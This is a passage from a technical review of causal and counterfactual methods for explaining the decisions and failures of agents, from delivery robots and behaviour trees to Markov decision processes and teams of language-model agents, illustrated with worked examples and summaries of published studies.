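Defining the outcome more specifically can sometimes make the extra variables unnecessary. If the outcome is "the robot stalled while picking up the parcel", the gripper fault is a but-for cause even in a flat model, because without it the robot would have stalled somewhere else. Distinguishing between failure types, as the car-crash work does, has this effect. This works only when the two faults would have produced visibly different failures, and it answers a narrower question than why the parcel was late.

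Preemption is also easy to confuse with two other cases in which no single event is a but-for cause.

| Case | Is one event enough by itself? | Did every event take effect? | Does a flat model pick out the right events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three delays | no | yes | yes |
| Two arsonists | yes | yes | yes |
| Gripper and lift | yes | no | no, it includes the lift |

Removing events and rerunning the task distinguishes the delays from the other two cases, but not the arsonists from the gripper and lift. Someone has to check what happened during the original run to tell those two apart.

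### Finding causes in a history of actions

The situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions, keeps the order of events because it represents a state of affairs by the sequence of actions that led to it. One kind of rule specifies when each action is possible, and another specifies how each property of the world changes after an action.

*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) builds on Batusov and Soutchanski's 2018 definition of causes. Given a history and an effect, the primary cause is the action that made the effect true, provided the effect then stayed true until the end of the history. Any earlier actions that made the primary cause possible or gave it that effect are indirect causes. A program can find them by applying the definition again, with "this action is possible and would produce the effect" as the new effect.

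In the jammed gripper example, the effect is that the robot has stalled. This became true when the gripper jammed, so the jam is the primary cause. Identifying this cause does not require considering what would have happened at the lift.

The three delays are now classified differently from before. The effect to explain is that the robot has lost more than 7 minutes. It has lost 4 minutes after the door and 8 after the lift, so the wait at the lift is the primary cause. The wait at the door is an indirect cause, because without it the robot would have lost only 4 minutes by the time it left the lift. The trolley isn't a cause, because the robot had already lost more than 7 minutes before the trolley delayed it.

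That is a reasonable answer to "when did this delivery become late?", but a poor guide to what to fix. Removing the wait at the lift still leaves 8 minutes of delay, and removing the trolley would have helped just as much. The flat model, with its three equal delays, is better for deciding what to fix.

In Khan's own example, a rescue drone takes off, and its controller warns it of a thunderstorm at one waypoint and asks it to visit another. The drone flies to the second waypoint and then on to its destination. The flight to the second waypoint is the primary cause of the visit. By the same definition, taking off is an indirect cause, because the drone has to be in the air before it can fly anywhere.

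Khan remarks that it is hardly useful to say a drone visited a waypoint because it flew there, so he extends the account to intentions. If a separate module recognises that the drone flew there because it intended to visit the waypoint, one can look for the cause of that intention, which was the controller's request. The work is a preliminary report with a worked example but no experiment, and it assumes that the module for recognising intentions already exists.

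Khan writes the drone's goals in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "before" to ordinary logic. One goal is to visit one place before another. Temporal logic could also express causes. "The gripper jams before the robot reaches the lift" describes a pattern in the run without a separate variable for each moment when the gripper might jam. Testing such a cause would still require a rule for choosing the alternative runs in which the pattern is absent.

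Achievement causes are not counterfactual, because their definition identifies what made the effect true without testing what would have happened otherwise. Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, try to add that test. They look for the shortest opening part of a history that meets two conditions. The effect must hold from the end of that part onwards, and it must not occur if one deletes that part and any later actions that then become impossible.

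Suppose somebody picks up block C, drops it, and then picks up block D. The cause of C being broken is the first two actions, and the definition correctly leaves out the third.

The definition has trouble with preemption. Suppose somebody picks up C and then D, and the effect is holding at least one of the two. Picking up C was enough to achieve this, but if that action is deleted, picking up D still produces the effect. The definition therefore counts both actions together as the cause. Liu and Belle acknowledge this, but do not think such examples prove that one formalism is better than another.

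In this example, a but-for test does not account for the order of events, even though the history records it. The structural model of the gripper succeeds because it both records what happened in between and uses a test that can hold part of that record fixed.

### Actions that make later actions possible

An early action can be pointless by itself. A StarCraft agent gains nothing from building barracks until it trains soldiers there and attacks with them. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

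People naturally include such later actions in their explanations. In a study reported in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations of StarCraft agents. The explanations most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of its situation. The next most frequent element was a reference to time, usually to something the agent would do later.

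The researchers therefore added a "distal" action to the explanations of Madumal and colleagues, meaning a later action that the current one enables. Their method has three parts:

1. A decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, learns to imitate the agent's choices from its recorded states and actions. It has only as many end points as the agent has actions, which keeps it readable.
2. A neural network for sequences predicts the distal action from what the agent has done so far.
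3. The hand-drawn graph of the game supplies the goal and filters out variables and actions that are not on the causal chain.

For example, a user might ask why the agent trained a soldier instead of building barracks. The answer is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that training a soldier lets it attack and destroy the enemy's units and buildings.

The decision tree addresses a weakness of the older method, whose equations describe the game but not the agent. The tree predicted the agent's next action better than those equations did in all six standard tasks, by about 3 percentage points in StarCraft and 11 for the two-legged walker. But the tree is an imitation of the agent, so a counterfactual about the tree is true of the agent only where the two agree.

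In one study, 90 people each took part in three game scenarios and received a different kind of explanation in each. They then predicted the agent's next action or, in the collaborative scenario, chose their own next action to help it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an opponent | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
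| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two slightly different figures for causal explanations in the first scenario. Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. Explanation ratings followed a similar pattern. The researchers do not know why collaboration makes such a difference. A plausible reason is that a partner has to prepare for the agent's next steps, not just recognise them as an onlooker does.

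The method does not check whether one action "enables" another. Its neural network learns which action tends to follow, not whether that action would otherwise have been impossible. The situation calculus has rules for when actions are possible, which would answer that question, but an agent that learned by trial and error usually has no such rules.

### Building the model from a behaviour tree

For robots that run on a behaviour tree, the controller itself records which steps depend on which. A behaviour tree is a branching plan whose end points either check a condition or carry out an action. At regular intervals, the program sends a signal through the tree from the top, and each part it reaches returns success, failure or "still running".

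Two kinds of branching point control the order. A sequence works through its parts from left to right and stops as soon as one does not succeed. A fallback also works from left to right, but stops as soon as one does not fail. The delivery robot's route could be a fallback with two parts:

1. a sequence: check that the short corridor is open, then take it;
2. take the long way.

On Monday the check failed, so the sequence failed, and the fallback moved on to the long way.

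*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how to turn a behaviour tree into a causal model automatically. Each part of the tree gets a variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and each action part gets a third for what it decided. The causal arrows between these variables follow the structure of the tree. For instance, whether the robot takes the long way depends on what the sequence to the left of that option in the tree returned.

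The user supplies the rest, including which facts about the world each part reads and changes, and how those facts affect one another. If an action changes a fact, the model gets a new copy of that fact's variable for the later moment, which prevents loops.

To answer a "why this and not that?" question, the program changes one earlier variable at a time and recomputes the result. If no single change produces the alternative, it tries pairs, then larger sets up to a limit, and returns every set of the smallest size that works. If the user asked why the agent took the long way on Monday, the answers would include the failed check and the closed corridor. They would include the cleaning only if the user had supplied the equation O = 1 − C. The user can ask follow-up questions to trace a cause back to earlier signals.

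Love and colleagues tested whether the program can find a known cause. They changed one variable at the start of a run, found the first difference in the robot's behaviour, and used the program to explain it. Across randomly generated trees, 706 of 1,800 changes altered the behaviour, and the program's explanations included the changed variable every time. They also did so every time in a simulated memory exercise between a robot and a user, where 196 of 200 changes altered the behaviour.

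A perfect score is to be expected, because the causal model contains the tree's own logic and the simulation's own rules, and a search that tries every single change should find the right variable. The tests are good evidence that the program works as intended, but not that a user's knowledge of a real environment would be accurate enough.

The search also fails on the gripper example, despite the intermediate variables. It only tries values that differ from the actual ones, so it never holds S2 at its actual value of 0. No single change gets the parcel there on time, and one of the pairs that work is "repair the gripper and unblock the lift". The search would therefore include the lift in an explanation even though the robot never reached it. A deeper model helps with preemption only if the test for causes allows variables to be held at their actual values.

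### Explanations that run back through time

Some conditions last for many steps, and their past values matter as well as their present ones. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) extends an earlier method that turns a causal graph into sentences. In its standard example, Hans has poor mobility because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his age, although his nutrition is good.

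The method chooses between "because" and "although" by checking whether each value is above or below a typical level and whether the arrow represents a helpful or harmful effect. The extended version has a separate copy of each variable for each time step, so Hans's mobility can depend on his earlier mobility as well as his present health. The result is an explanation tree whose root is the value the user asked about. Its branches lead back to the values that explain it, with one short sentence for each, down to a chosen depth.

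Dhami and Kersting apply the method to artificial time series and to a two-dimensional game, where the explanations show differences between two agents' behaviour. They point out that "why" in their method is not directly tied to counterfactuals. The method's rules can also produce odd explanations. If robots usually wait 5 minutes at the lift, a 4-minute wait counts as short, so the explanation would be that the parcel was late *although* the wait at the lift was short, even though those 4 minutes used up more than half of the spare time. These explanations are useful for comparing one case with others, but they don't identify which changes would have made the parcel arrive on time.

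### What the extra depth costs

The search grows quickly as a model gains steps. The memory exercise of Love and colleagues has a behaviour tree with 33 parts and 26 facts about the world, and its causal model has 177 variables and 406 arrows. A question about the last variable could involve up to 15,400 pairs of earlier ones, compared with 105 pairs for a flat model of 15 obstacles. If the test also allows freezing, each additional intermediate variable doubles the number of sets to freeze.

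The modeller also has to know more. A flat model of a crash needs only a list of obstacles and a simulator. The distal explanations depend on a hand-drawn graph, and the researchers admit that drawing one may become infeasible in larger tasks. In the behaviour-tree method, leaving out an arrow can remove correct explanations from the results without warning. An analyst can freeze a variable like S2 only if the simulator lets her control it. She can easily delete a blocked lift from a simulated building, but it takes more work to keep the lift blocked and have the robot pass it anyway.

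The results can also be hard to read. In the memory exercise, the program returned an average of 8.5 explanations per question, and as many as 38. Many may describe successive points on the same chain, like the failed check and the closed corridor. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the explanations by relevance, but they have not tested them on users.

So it makes sense to start with a flat model and add to it only where it gives the wrong answer to the question being asked. The gripper example needed only two more variables, and a developer could tell they were needed because the robot's log has no entry for the lift.

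## Tasks with chance, and runs by language-model agents

The crash analyses relied on repeatable runs, but many tasks are less repeatable. A lift may come sooner on one run than on the next, and a language model given the same instructions twice may write two different plans.

### One successful replay

Suppose the delivery robot waits for a lift on a busy afternoon, and the parcel is late. A developer thinks the robot should have taken the ramp. She goes back to that choice in a simulator and sends the robot up the ramp, and the parcel arrives on time.

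However, the simulator draws new crowds and new lift arrivals in every run. When she replays the afternoon from the same moment and leaves the robot waiting for the lift, the parcel arrives on time in 3 out of 10 replays. If that is the true rate, a change that made no difference would still have passed her test 30% of the time. If she tests ten irrelevant steps with one altered replay each, the probability that at least one looks like the cause is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

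So she has to compare success rates with and without the change. Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 out of 10 replays with the ramp. That is some evidence that the ramp helps, but an irrelevant change would do at least as well about 5% of the time, and if she tests ten irrelevant changes, there is a 38% chance that at least one will. If the agent succeeded in 30 out of 100 replays without the ramp and 60 out of 100 with it, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

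Even then, she has learned about afternoons like this one in general, but not whether the ramp would have got this parcel there on time. The parcel was late, as 70% are on such afternoons when the robot waits for the lift. The ramp gets 60 of every 100 parcels there on time. If it never makes a parcel late that the lift would have delivered on time, it rescues 30 of every 70 late parcels, or 43%. If it makes all of those on-time parcels late, its 60 successes all come from the 70 late parcels, and it rescues 86%. Both possibilities fit every experiment, as with the storeroom doors.

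### Keeping the luck of the original run

To get a single answer, one has to say how the luck of the original run carries over to the altered one. In a Markov decision process, that means choosing the function f that turns a state Sₜ, an action Aₜ and the chance Uₜ at that step into the next state:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

The transition probabilities specify how often each next state occurs but not the function f.

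*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes. The agent took one action and outcome 2 occurred, and the question is what would have happened if it had taken another action.

| Outcome | Probability, action taken | Probability, other action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
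| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

A program could produce these probabilities by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and dividing that interval into stretches with lengths equal to the outcomes' probabilities. If the stretches come in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the other action, the same number gives outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4 instead.

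Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. The observed outcome may change to a different one only if the other action multiplies the different outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the example, only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2.

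Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It produces each next state as follows:

1. For every possible next state, draw a random number g = −log(−log u), where u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. (Such numbers follow the Gumbel distribution.)
2. Add g to the logarithm of that state's probability.
3. Choose the state with the highest total.

This method reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. To compute a counterfactual, one keeps only the draws that make the observed state win, substitutes the other action's probabilities, and checks which state wins. In the example, outcome 2 would have occurred again with a probability of 77% and outcome 4 with 23%, although a fresh run with the other action ends in outcome 4 half the time.

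With only two outcomes, stability implies that a change that raises the success rate never causes a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. The ramp would then have had a 43% chance of rescuing the late parcel, which is the bottom of the range. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can show that stability holds.

They use the method to debug a treatment policy for simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A program learned the policy from 1,000 patient records that omitted blood glucose and diabetes. According to two standard estimates, the learned policy was better than the one used to treat those patients, but it was actually worse. The average over counterfactual trajectories overestimated its performance just as much.

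The individual trajectories were more useful. About 10% of the patients died in the observed run but were most often discharged in the counterfactual ones. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these patients and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was false, but examining it helped them discover that the model did not include glucose.

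### A better sequence with few changes

A developer or doctor may want to know which few actions in a run to change to improve the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) look for the alternative with the highest expected reward that differs from the observed run in at most k actions. They first use the Gumbel-max model to calculate counterfactual transition probabilities for every step, then work backwards from the last step.

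Let h(s, n, c) be the best expected reward from state s with n steps left and at most c changes still allowed. It is the larger of two quantities:

- keep the observed action a*: r(s, a*) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a*) h(s′, n − 1, c)
- switch to the best other action a: r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, n − 1, c − 1)

P stands for the counterfactual probabilities at that step. When c is 0, only the first option remains. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the altered run could unfold in several ways and the best remaining changes depend on which one occurs.

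Counting changes step by step is awkward because the logged actions may no longer make sense after the first change. If the robot takes the ramp instead of the lift, the next action in its log may still be "leave the lift", and doing anything more sensible counts as a second change.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each state was one of five levels of severity, and each action was one of 11 themes for a weekly session. With up to three changes, only 20% of patients had an expected improvement of more than 3%. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The main change was to replace some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist they consulted found this sensible.

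The small gains could mean that most therapists had chosen nearly the best themes, or that the model is too coarse to find better ones. The transition probabilities come from the same patients' records, and therapists may choose a theme because of something that a five-level severity score misses. The physicians' choices made the drug look good for the same reason.

### When the original run stops mattering

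Each change can take the alternative run further from the original. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows that under the Gumbel-max model, the original run may then have no effect on the answer.

Suppose a crowd blocked the robot on the ground floor at 10:05, but in the alternative run it is on the second floor by then. From there, it can't reach any of the places it could have reached next in the original run. The Gumbel-max model gives every place its own independent random number, and the original run provides information only about the places the robot could reach at the time. The counterfactual probabilities on the second floor are therefore the ordinary transition probabilities, and from there on the counterfactual is the same as a forecast for any robot in that position.

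Kazemi and colleagues address this by restricting the search. The observed run has an immediate influence on a state and action in the alternative run if at least one state could come next in both runs. They let the alternative run leave this influence only where it could return within a chosen number of steps, and they remove actions that might take it further away.

In a small grid world, the observed agent fell into a dangerous square at the third step. With a limit of six steps or fewer, the search found no improvement, because every permitted path led back to the danger. With a limit of seven, it found a path to the goal as good as the best unrestricted one.

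Another test simulated an epidemic with one infected person and nine who could catch the disease. The observed agent did nothing for seven steps. Without the restriction, the best single change is to vaccinate the infected person at the start, which in this model ends the epidemic.

That is excellent advice even if the later course of the original epidemic had no bearing on it. An answer does not become false because the original run stops influencing it. The loss of influence matters more to someone who wants to know how this particular patient or delivery would have turned out, and an explanation for that reader should mark where it becomes a forecast.

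The loss of influence is also partly due to the choice of model. A busy afternoon may slow the robot on every floor, and a model with a variable for crowds would use signs of crowding on one floor to predict delays upstairs. Modelling choices also change the answer for the late parcel, even though the building stays the same. If the only outcomes are "late" and "on time", the Gumbel-max answer is 43%. If the developer records separate "late" and "on time" outcomes for the lift and the ramp, the two actions no longer share any outcomes, and the answer becomes 60%, the ramp's ordinary success rate.

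### A range instead of one answer

One can calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, instead of choosing a single model. Doing this directly is impractical because the number of possible responses to chance grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) prove in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* that short formulas give these limits exactly.

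Without further assumptions, the limits are often useless. Lally and colleagues therefore add counterfactual stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity. Having observed an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual than in an ordinary run, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. Applied to Oberst and Sontag's example, their formulas give these ranges:

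| Outcome | Ordinary probability, other action | No further assumptions | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 (observed) | 25% | 0–100% | 50–100% | 77% |
| 3 | 25% | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0–100% | 0–50% | 23% |

The Gumbel-max answers lie inside the ranges here, but they can fall outside. In another of Lally and colleagues' examples, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability from 60% to 65% for an outcome that was possible but did not occur, which violates monotonicity. Monotonicity, like stability, can't be tested, and Lally and colleagues give formulas that don't assume it for settings where an expert thinks it doesn't hold.

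The width of the ranges depends heavily on how random the task is. It averaged 0.08 in a grid world with little randomness and 0.55 in the same grid with much more, wide enough to make many individual answers uninformative. Without the added assumptions, the widths were 0.10 and 0.65, so those assumptions were not the main reason for the narrower ranges.

To find better actions, Lally and colleagues maximise the worst-case reward that the ranges allow. The resulting policies had a better worst case than Gumbel-max policies in all five test environments, as they were designed to. The drawback showed in the very random grid, where they often kept to the observed actions because no change was sure to help. Gumbel-max policies sometimes got more reward there and sometimes much less. The caution seems justified for an explanation that may assign blame, because "a different action would have saved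 the patient" is a serious claim to make if it holds in only some of the models that fit the evidence.

These ranges assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for error in estimating them from data. Their method finds the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen level in every compatible model. They compare this to finding an actual cause, except that the improvement has to hold on average rather than in one known run.

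The number of actions that must change depends on what counts as a better outcome. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing a single action would have kept most alternative runs out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% would have reached it. Gumbel-max models often underestimated the number of changes needed, especially in the less random grid world and an aircraft task.

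With 100,000 simulated runs, the method needed only slightly more changes than one given the true probabilities. Few real settings have that much data. The therapy study had 73 runs, so ranges that accurately reflected its uncertainty would probably have been wide.

### A different prompt to a language-model agent

Part of this uncertainty can be removed when the agent is built on a language model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If that program uses the Gumbel-max method, the Gumbel-max model correctly describes the agent's software and is no longer an assumption. If the program also saves its random numbers, the random draws in the original run are known.

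*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) uses this to work out what would have happened if a user had given an agent a different prompt. Its causal model has four main variables: the prompt X, the agent's action A, the feedback Z from the environment, and the agent's report Y.

| Variable | Depends on | Background variable |
|---|---|---|
| X | the user | none in the model |
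| A | X | U_A, the saved random numbers for the action |
| Z | A | U_Z, chance and unseen conditions in the environment |
| Y | X, A and Z | U_Y, the saved random numbers for the report |

Only U_Z is unknown, and a neural network trained on simulator runs infers it from the action and the feedback. The agent then receives the new prompt with the old U_A and produces a new action. The simulator runs that action with the inferred U_Z, and the agent writes a new report with the old U_Y. This is the full procedure of inferring, intervening and recomputing, which CEMA and AXIS only approximate.

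In the tests, users asked an agent to configure a 5G base station, for example by setting the number of devices and how the station shares its capacity among them. A detailed simulation replaced the real network, and the method could use only a simplified version. Farzaneh and colleagues obtained the true counterfactual by rerunning the detailed simulation with the new prompt and the original random seed. They compared their method with independent reruns, which draw all chance events afresh. For 100 test cases, GPT-4 also judged which of the three reports was closest to the true one.

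| Method | Error in data rate | Error in delay | Closest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance carried over, simplified simulation | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92 |
| Independent rerun, detailed simulation | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8 |
| Independent rerun, simplified simulation | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0 |

Carrying over the chance conditions in a rough simulation thus came closer than rerunning the "real" network with new ones. This is strong evidence that a plain rerun is a poor substitute for a counterfactual, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a physical network. Both simulations used the same software and layout, so they probably resembled each other more than a simulation resembles a physical network.

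Farzaneh and colleagues also generate several candidate reports by drawing different values of U_Z. They use 150 cases with known answers to decide which candidates to keep and when to stop. The user chooses how often the method may fail to include a good enough report, and the method is statistically guaranteed to stay below that rate with high probability. But the known answers come from rerunning the past with the same chance conditions, which is possible in a simulation but not on a physical network, and a guarantee calibrated in simulation would apply only to the simulation.

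The method also covers only one prompt, one round of action and one report, but agents that work in teams exchange many messages before they fail.

### Which step made the team fail?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for finding the source of such failures. It contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents, some designed by hand and some generated by an algorithm. Each of its 184 annotations identifies the agent responsible and the "decisive error" step that led directly to the failure, with an explanation in plain language. One measure, agent-level accuracy, is the percentage of failures for which a method correctly identifies the responsible agent.

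A but-for test is a natural way to define "decisive". A step is decisive if the team would have succeeded had that step been correct. Suppose a team has to report how many parcels a building received in March.

1. The planner asks for the March records.
2. The searcher opens the February file.
3. The checker notices and opens the March file.
4. The calculator adds up the entries but leaves out a page.
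5. The writer reports the wrong total.

Step 4 passes the test, since a correct sum would have led to a correct report. Step 5 also passes, because replacing the report with the right number makes the team succeed too. The last step of almost any failed run passes if the correction may contain the answer. The test therefore needs a rule about corrections, such as allowing only what the agent could have worked out from the information it had. Under that rule, step 5 fails the test, because the writer had only the calculator's total.

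The February file is an obvious mistake, but correcting it would not change the outcome because the checker had already repaired it. If the team had a limited number of messages and the repair used up the one it needed to check the sum, the wrong file would matter in the same way as one of several delays.

Now suppose the March file was also an outdated copy with a week missing. Correcting the calculator's sum alone leaves the total wrong, and so does finding the right copy alone. Neither error is a but-for cause, although correcting both would have saved the task. If a dataset labels only one step as the cause of this failure, the choice has to follow a convention, such as taking the earliest error. A method could then score lower for naming the other error, even though it contributed equally to the failure.

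Correcting a step can also change the agents' later plans. If the planner had asked for the parcel database instead of the file, steps 2 to 5 might never have happened. If the later messages were kept, the calculator would add up numbers from pages that no agent had opened. The team therefore has to continue from the corrected step without reusing those messages, and it may then make new mistakes or succeed by luck.

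A language model that only reads the log can't observe what the agents would have done after a correction, so it has to judge this from whatever implicit causal model of the team it has learned. Reading the log takes little compute, and it may be the only option when the tools or web pages the agents used have since changed. High agreement with the annotations would show that a method finds the steps annotators blame, but not that correcting those steps would make the task succeed. To test that, someone has to correct the steps and rerun the task.

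With agents that behave partly at random, the rerun again has to measure rates. A developer could keep the log up to a given step, let the team continue from there 100 times, and repeat this for each step. The results might look like this:

| Part of the log kept | Continuations that succeed |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| up to step 1, the plan | 60% |
| up to step 2, the wrong file | 45% |
| up to step 3, the right file | 60% |
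| up to step 4, the incomplete sum | 5% |

The wrong file lowered the chance of success, and the repair restored it. The incomplete sum lowered it for the rest of the run. If the March file had also been an outdated copy, the success rate would have fallen at step 3 as well, so this approach can detect more than one error. It took 500 runs for a five-step log, and the developer has to restore the team's tools and files to their state at each point.

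Looking for a drop in the success rate can also miss a fault completely. Each rate measures how often the team succeeds if its agents act as they usually do from that point on. If the calculator leaves out a page every time, the success rate is already close to zero before step 4 and can barely fall when the error occurs. To find such a fault, the developer has to replace the sum with a correct one and compare the success rates with and without the replacement.

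## What can change, and which explanations it makes false

Correcting one step and rerunning a task tests an explanation only if everything else still works as it did in the original run. That becomes unlikely over months, as contractors alter the building, managers rewrite the cleaning schedule, engineers retrain the robot, and other robots start work in the same corridors. Each change makes some explanations false and leaves others true. A causal model helps to tell them apart because each of its equations describes one mechanism.

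### The delivery robot after a refit

Suppose builders refit the delivery robot's building. The cleaners now leave the short corridor open while they work, but a timer sometimes closes a new fire door across it. Let T be 1 if the timer has closed the door when the robot arrives, and 0 otherwise. T comes from outside the model, and the equation O = 1 − T replaces O = 1 − C.

On the first Monday after the refit, the cleaners are at work and the timer has closed the door, so C = 1 and T = 1. The lamp is on, the robot goes the long way round and the parcel is late, just as on the earlier Monday. But the old and new models give different answers about what would have changed the outcome.

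| Claim about that day | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Had the corridor been open, the robot would have taken it | true | true |
| Had there been no cleaning, the lamp would have been off | true | true |
| Had there been no cleaning, the robot would have taken the short corridor | true | false |
| Had the timer left the door open, the robot would have taken the short corridor | no variable for the timer | true |

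Setting C to 0 tests the third claim. In the old model, the corridor opens and the robot takes it. In the new model, the corridor stays closed because T is still 1, so the robot still goes the long way round. A manager who trusted the old explanation might cancel the cleaning, which would leave the building dirty and the parcels still late.

Only the equation for O has changed. If we know the facts of the day, a counterfactual depends only on the equations that carry the effect of the supposed change to the outcome. The claim about cleaning and the route depends on the equation for O, so it no longer holds. A counterfactual that begins "Had the corridor been open" sets O directly instead of using its equation, so the new equation doesn't affect it.

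### Five kinds of change

The refit changed which variables influence the corridor. Other changes affect other parts of the model. Each example below starts from the original building.

| What changes | Example | Still true | No longer true |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a background condition occurs | Cleaning on four days in five instead of one | Every counterfactual about a day whose background values are known | "One parcel in five is late" |
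| One mechanism, with the same inputs | An electrician rewires the lamp to light when there is no cleaning: W = 1 − C | Everything about the corridor, the route and the parcel | "Had there been no cleaning, the lamp would have been off" |
| The causal links | The refit: O depends on T instead of C | "Had the corridor been open, the robot would have taken it" | "Had there been no cleaning, the robot would have taken the short corridor" |
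| The set of variables | A second robot starts work and sometimes blocks the short corridor | The old explanations, on days when the second robot stays away | "Had the corridor been open, the parcel would have been on time", on days when the second robot is in the way |
| The agent's policy | After retraining, the robot follows the lamp: R = 1 − W | "Had there been no cleaning, the corridor would have been open" | "Had the corridor been open, the robot would have taken it" |

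These kinds of change can overlap. The refit, for example, also added the variable T. A change can also make a false explanation true. "Had the lamp been off, the robot would have taken the short corridor" was false of the original robot but is true of the retrained one.

Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2022), in *Counterfactual Transportability*, work out which counterfactual probabilities carry over from one setting to another. They mark a variable if its equation, or the probabilities of its background variables, might differ between the settings. They break a counterfactual question into factors, each about variables whose direct causes have fixed values. A factor has the same probability in both settings if none of its variables is marked.

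In an example from Correa and colleagues, researchers in the United States want to know how compulsory schooling affects people's well-being other than through income. Australian researchers have run an experiment on schooling and income, but the Americans believe that income affects how people judge their well-being differently in the two countries. Neither country's data are enough alone, so the answer combines the effect of schooling on income from the Australian experiment with the relation of schooling and income to well-being from an American survey. When Correa and colleagues' algorithm can't find such a combination, no other method can answer the question from the same data without further assumptions.

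Someone who knows what might have changed has to supply the marks, because the data may not show it. If late parcels rise from 20% to 80%, the cause could be more frequent cleaning or a timer on a fire door, and a log that omits both the cleaning schedule and the timer won't show which.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives a medical version of this problem. Researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York, where people's language skills are different. Language skills don't affect the outcome, but they vary with age, which may affect it and wasn't recorded. If the two populations have the same age distribution but New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If the age distributions differ, the effect may need adjusting, even though the recorded data can be the same in both cases.

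### When only the frequencies change

More frequent cleaning doesn't change any of the causal model's equations. If cleaning happens in the original building on four days in five instead of one day in five, more parcels are late, but the explanation of any particular late parcel stays the same.

Frequencies do matter when the background values are unknown. Suppose a spill also closes the corridor on one day in ten, independently of the cleaning. The log records that the corridor was closed but not why. Without the cleaning, it would have been open only if there was no spill that day. Given that the corridor was closed, the probability of this is 0.18/0.28, or 64%, if cleaning happens on one day in five, and 0.72/0.82, or 88%, if it happens on four days in five. The equations are the same in both cases, but the background values are inferred from different prior probabilities.

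Advice about what to do next time is more fragile, because it has to work under conditions that nobody has observed yet. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study advice to people whom an automated system has turned down, for example for a loan. If the advice is to get a degree, following it takes several years, and by then a degree may no longer be enough to get the loan.

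The best advice for a group of similar people provably remains the best if the classifier stays the same and the process behind people's circumstances is stationary, meaning it has no trends. Otherwise the advice can stop working. Asking people to do more than the minimum gives some protection, but for any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail. In simulations with existing methods, the share of recommendations that still worked after 50 time steps fell as the trend became stronger.

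For linear classifiers, De Toni and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much the effect of the advice can change. The bound depends on how far people's circumstances have shifted and how much retraining has altered the classifier. An agent's advice can likewise stop working because the agent's surroundings or the agent itself has changed.

### How accurate predictions hide a stale model

Suppose that, after the refit, someone programmed the timer for the cleaning days, so T and C are equal every day. The old equation, O = 1 − C, then still gives the right value for the corridor, and the old model predicts every route correctly. Comparing predicted routes with actual ones will therefore never reveal an error, even though the model's explanation that cleaning made each parcel late is false.

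A third possibility is that the timer receives a signal from the cleaning schedule, so cancelling the cleaning would also stop the timer and open the corridor. The claim about cleaning would then be true, and the log would look the same. Two tests on cleaning days distinguish all three arrangements.

| Test | Cleaning closes the corridor | Separately programmed timer closes it | Timer that follows the schedule closes it |
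|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the cleaning and leave the timer alone | short corridor | long way | short corridor |
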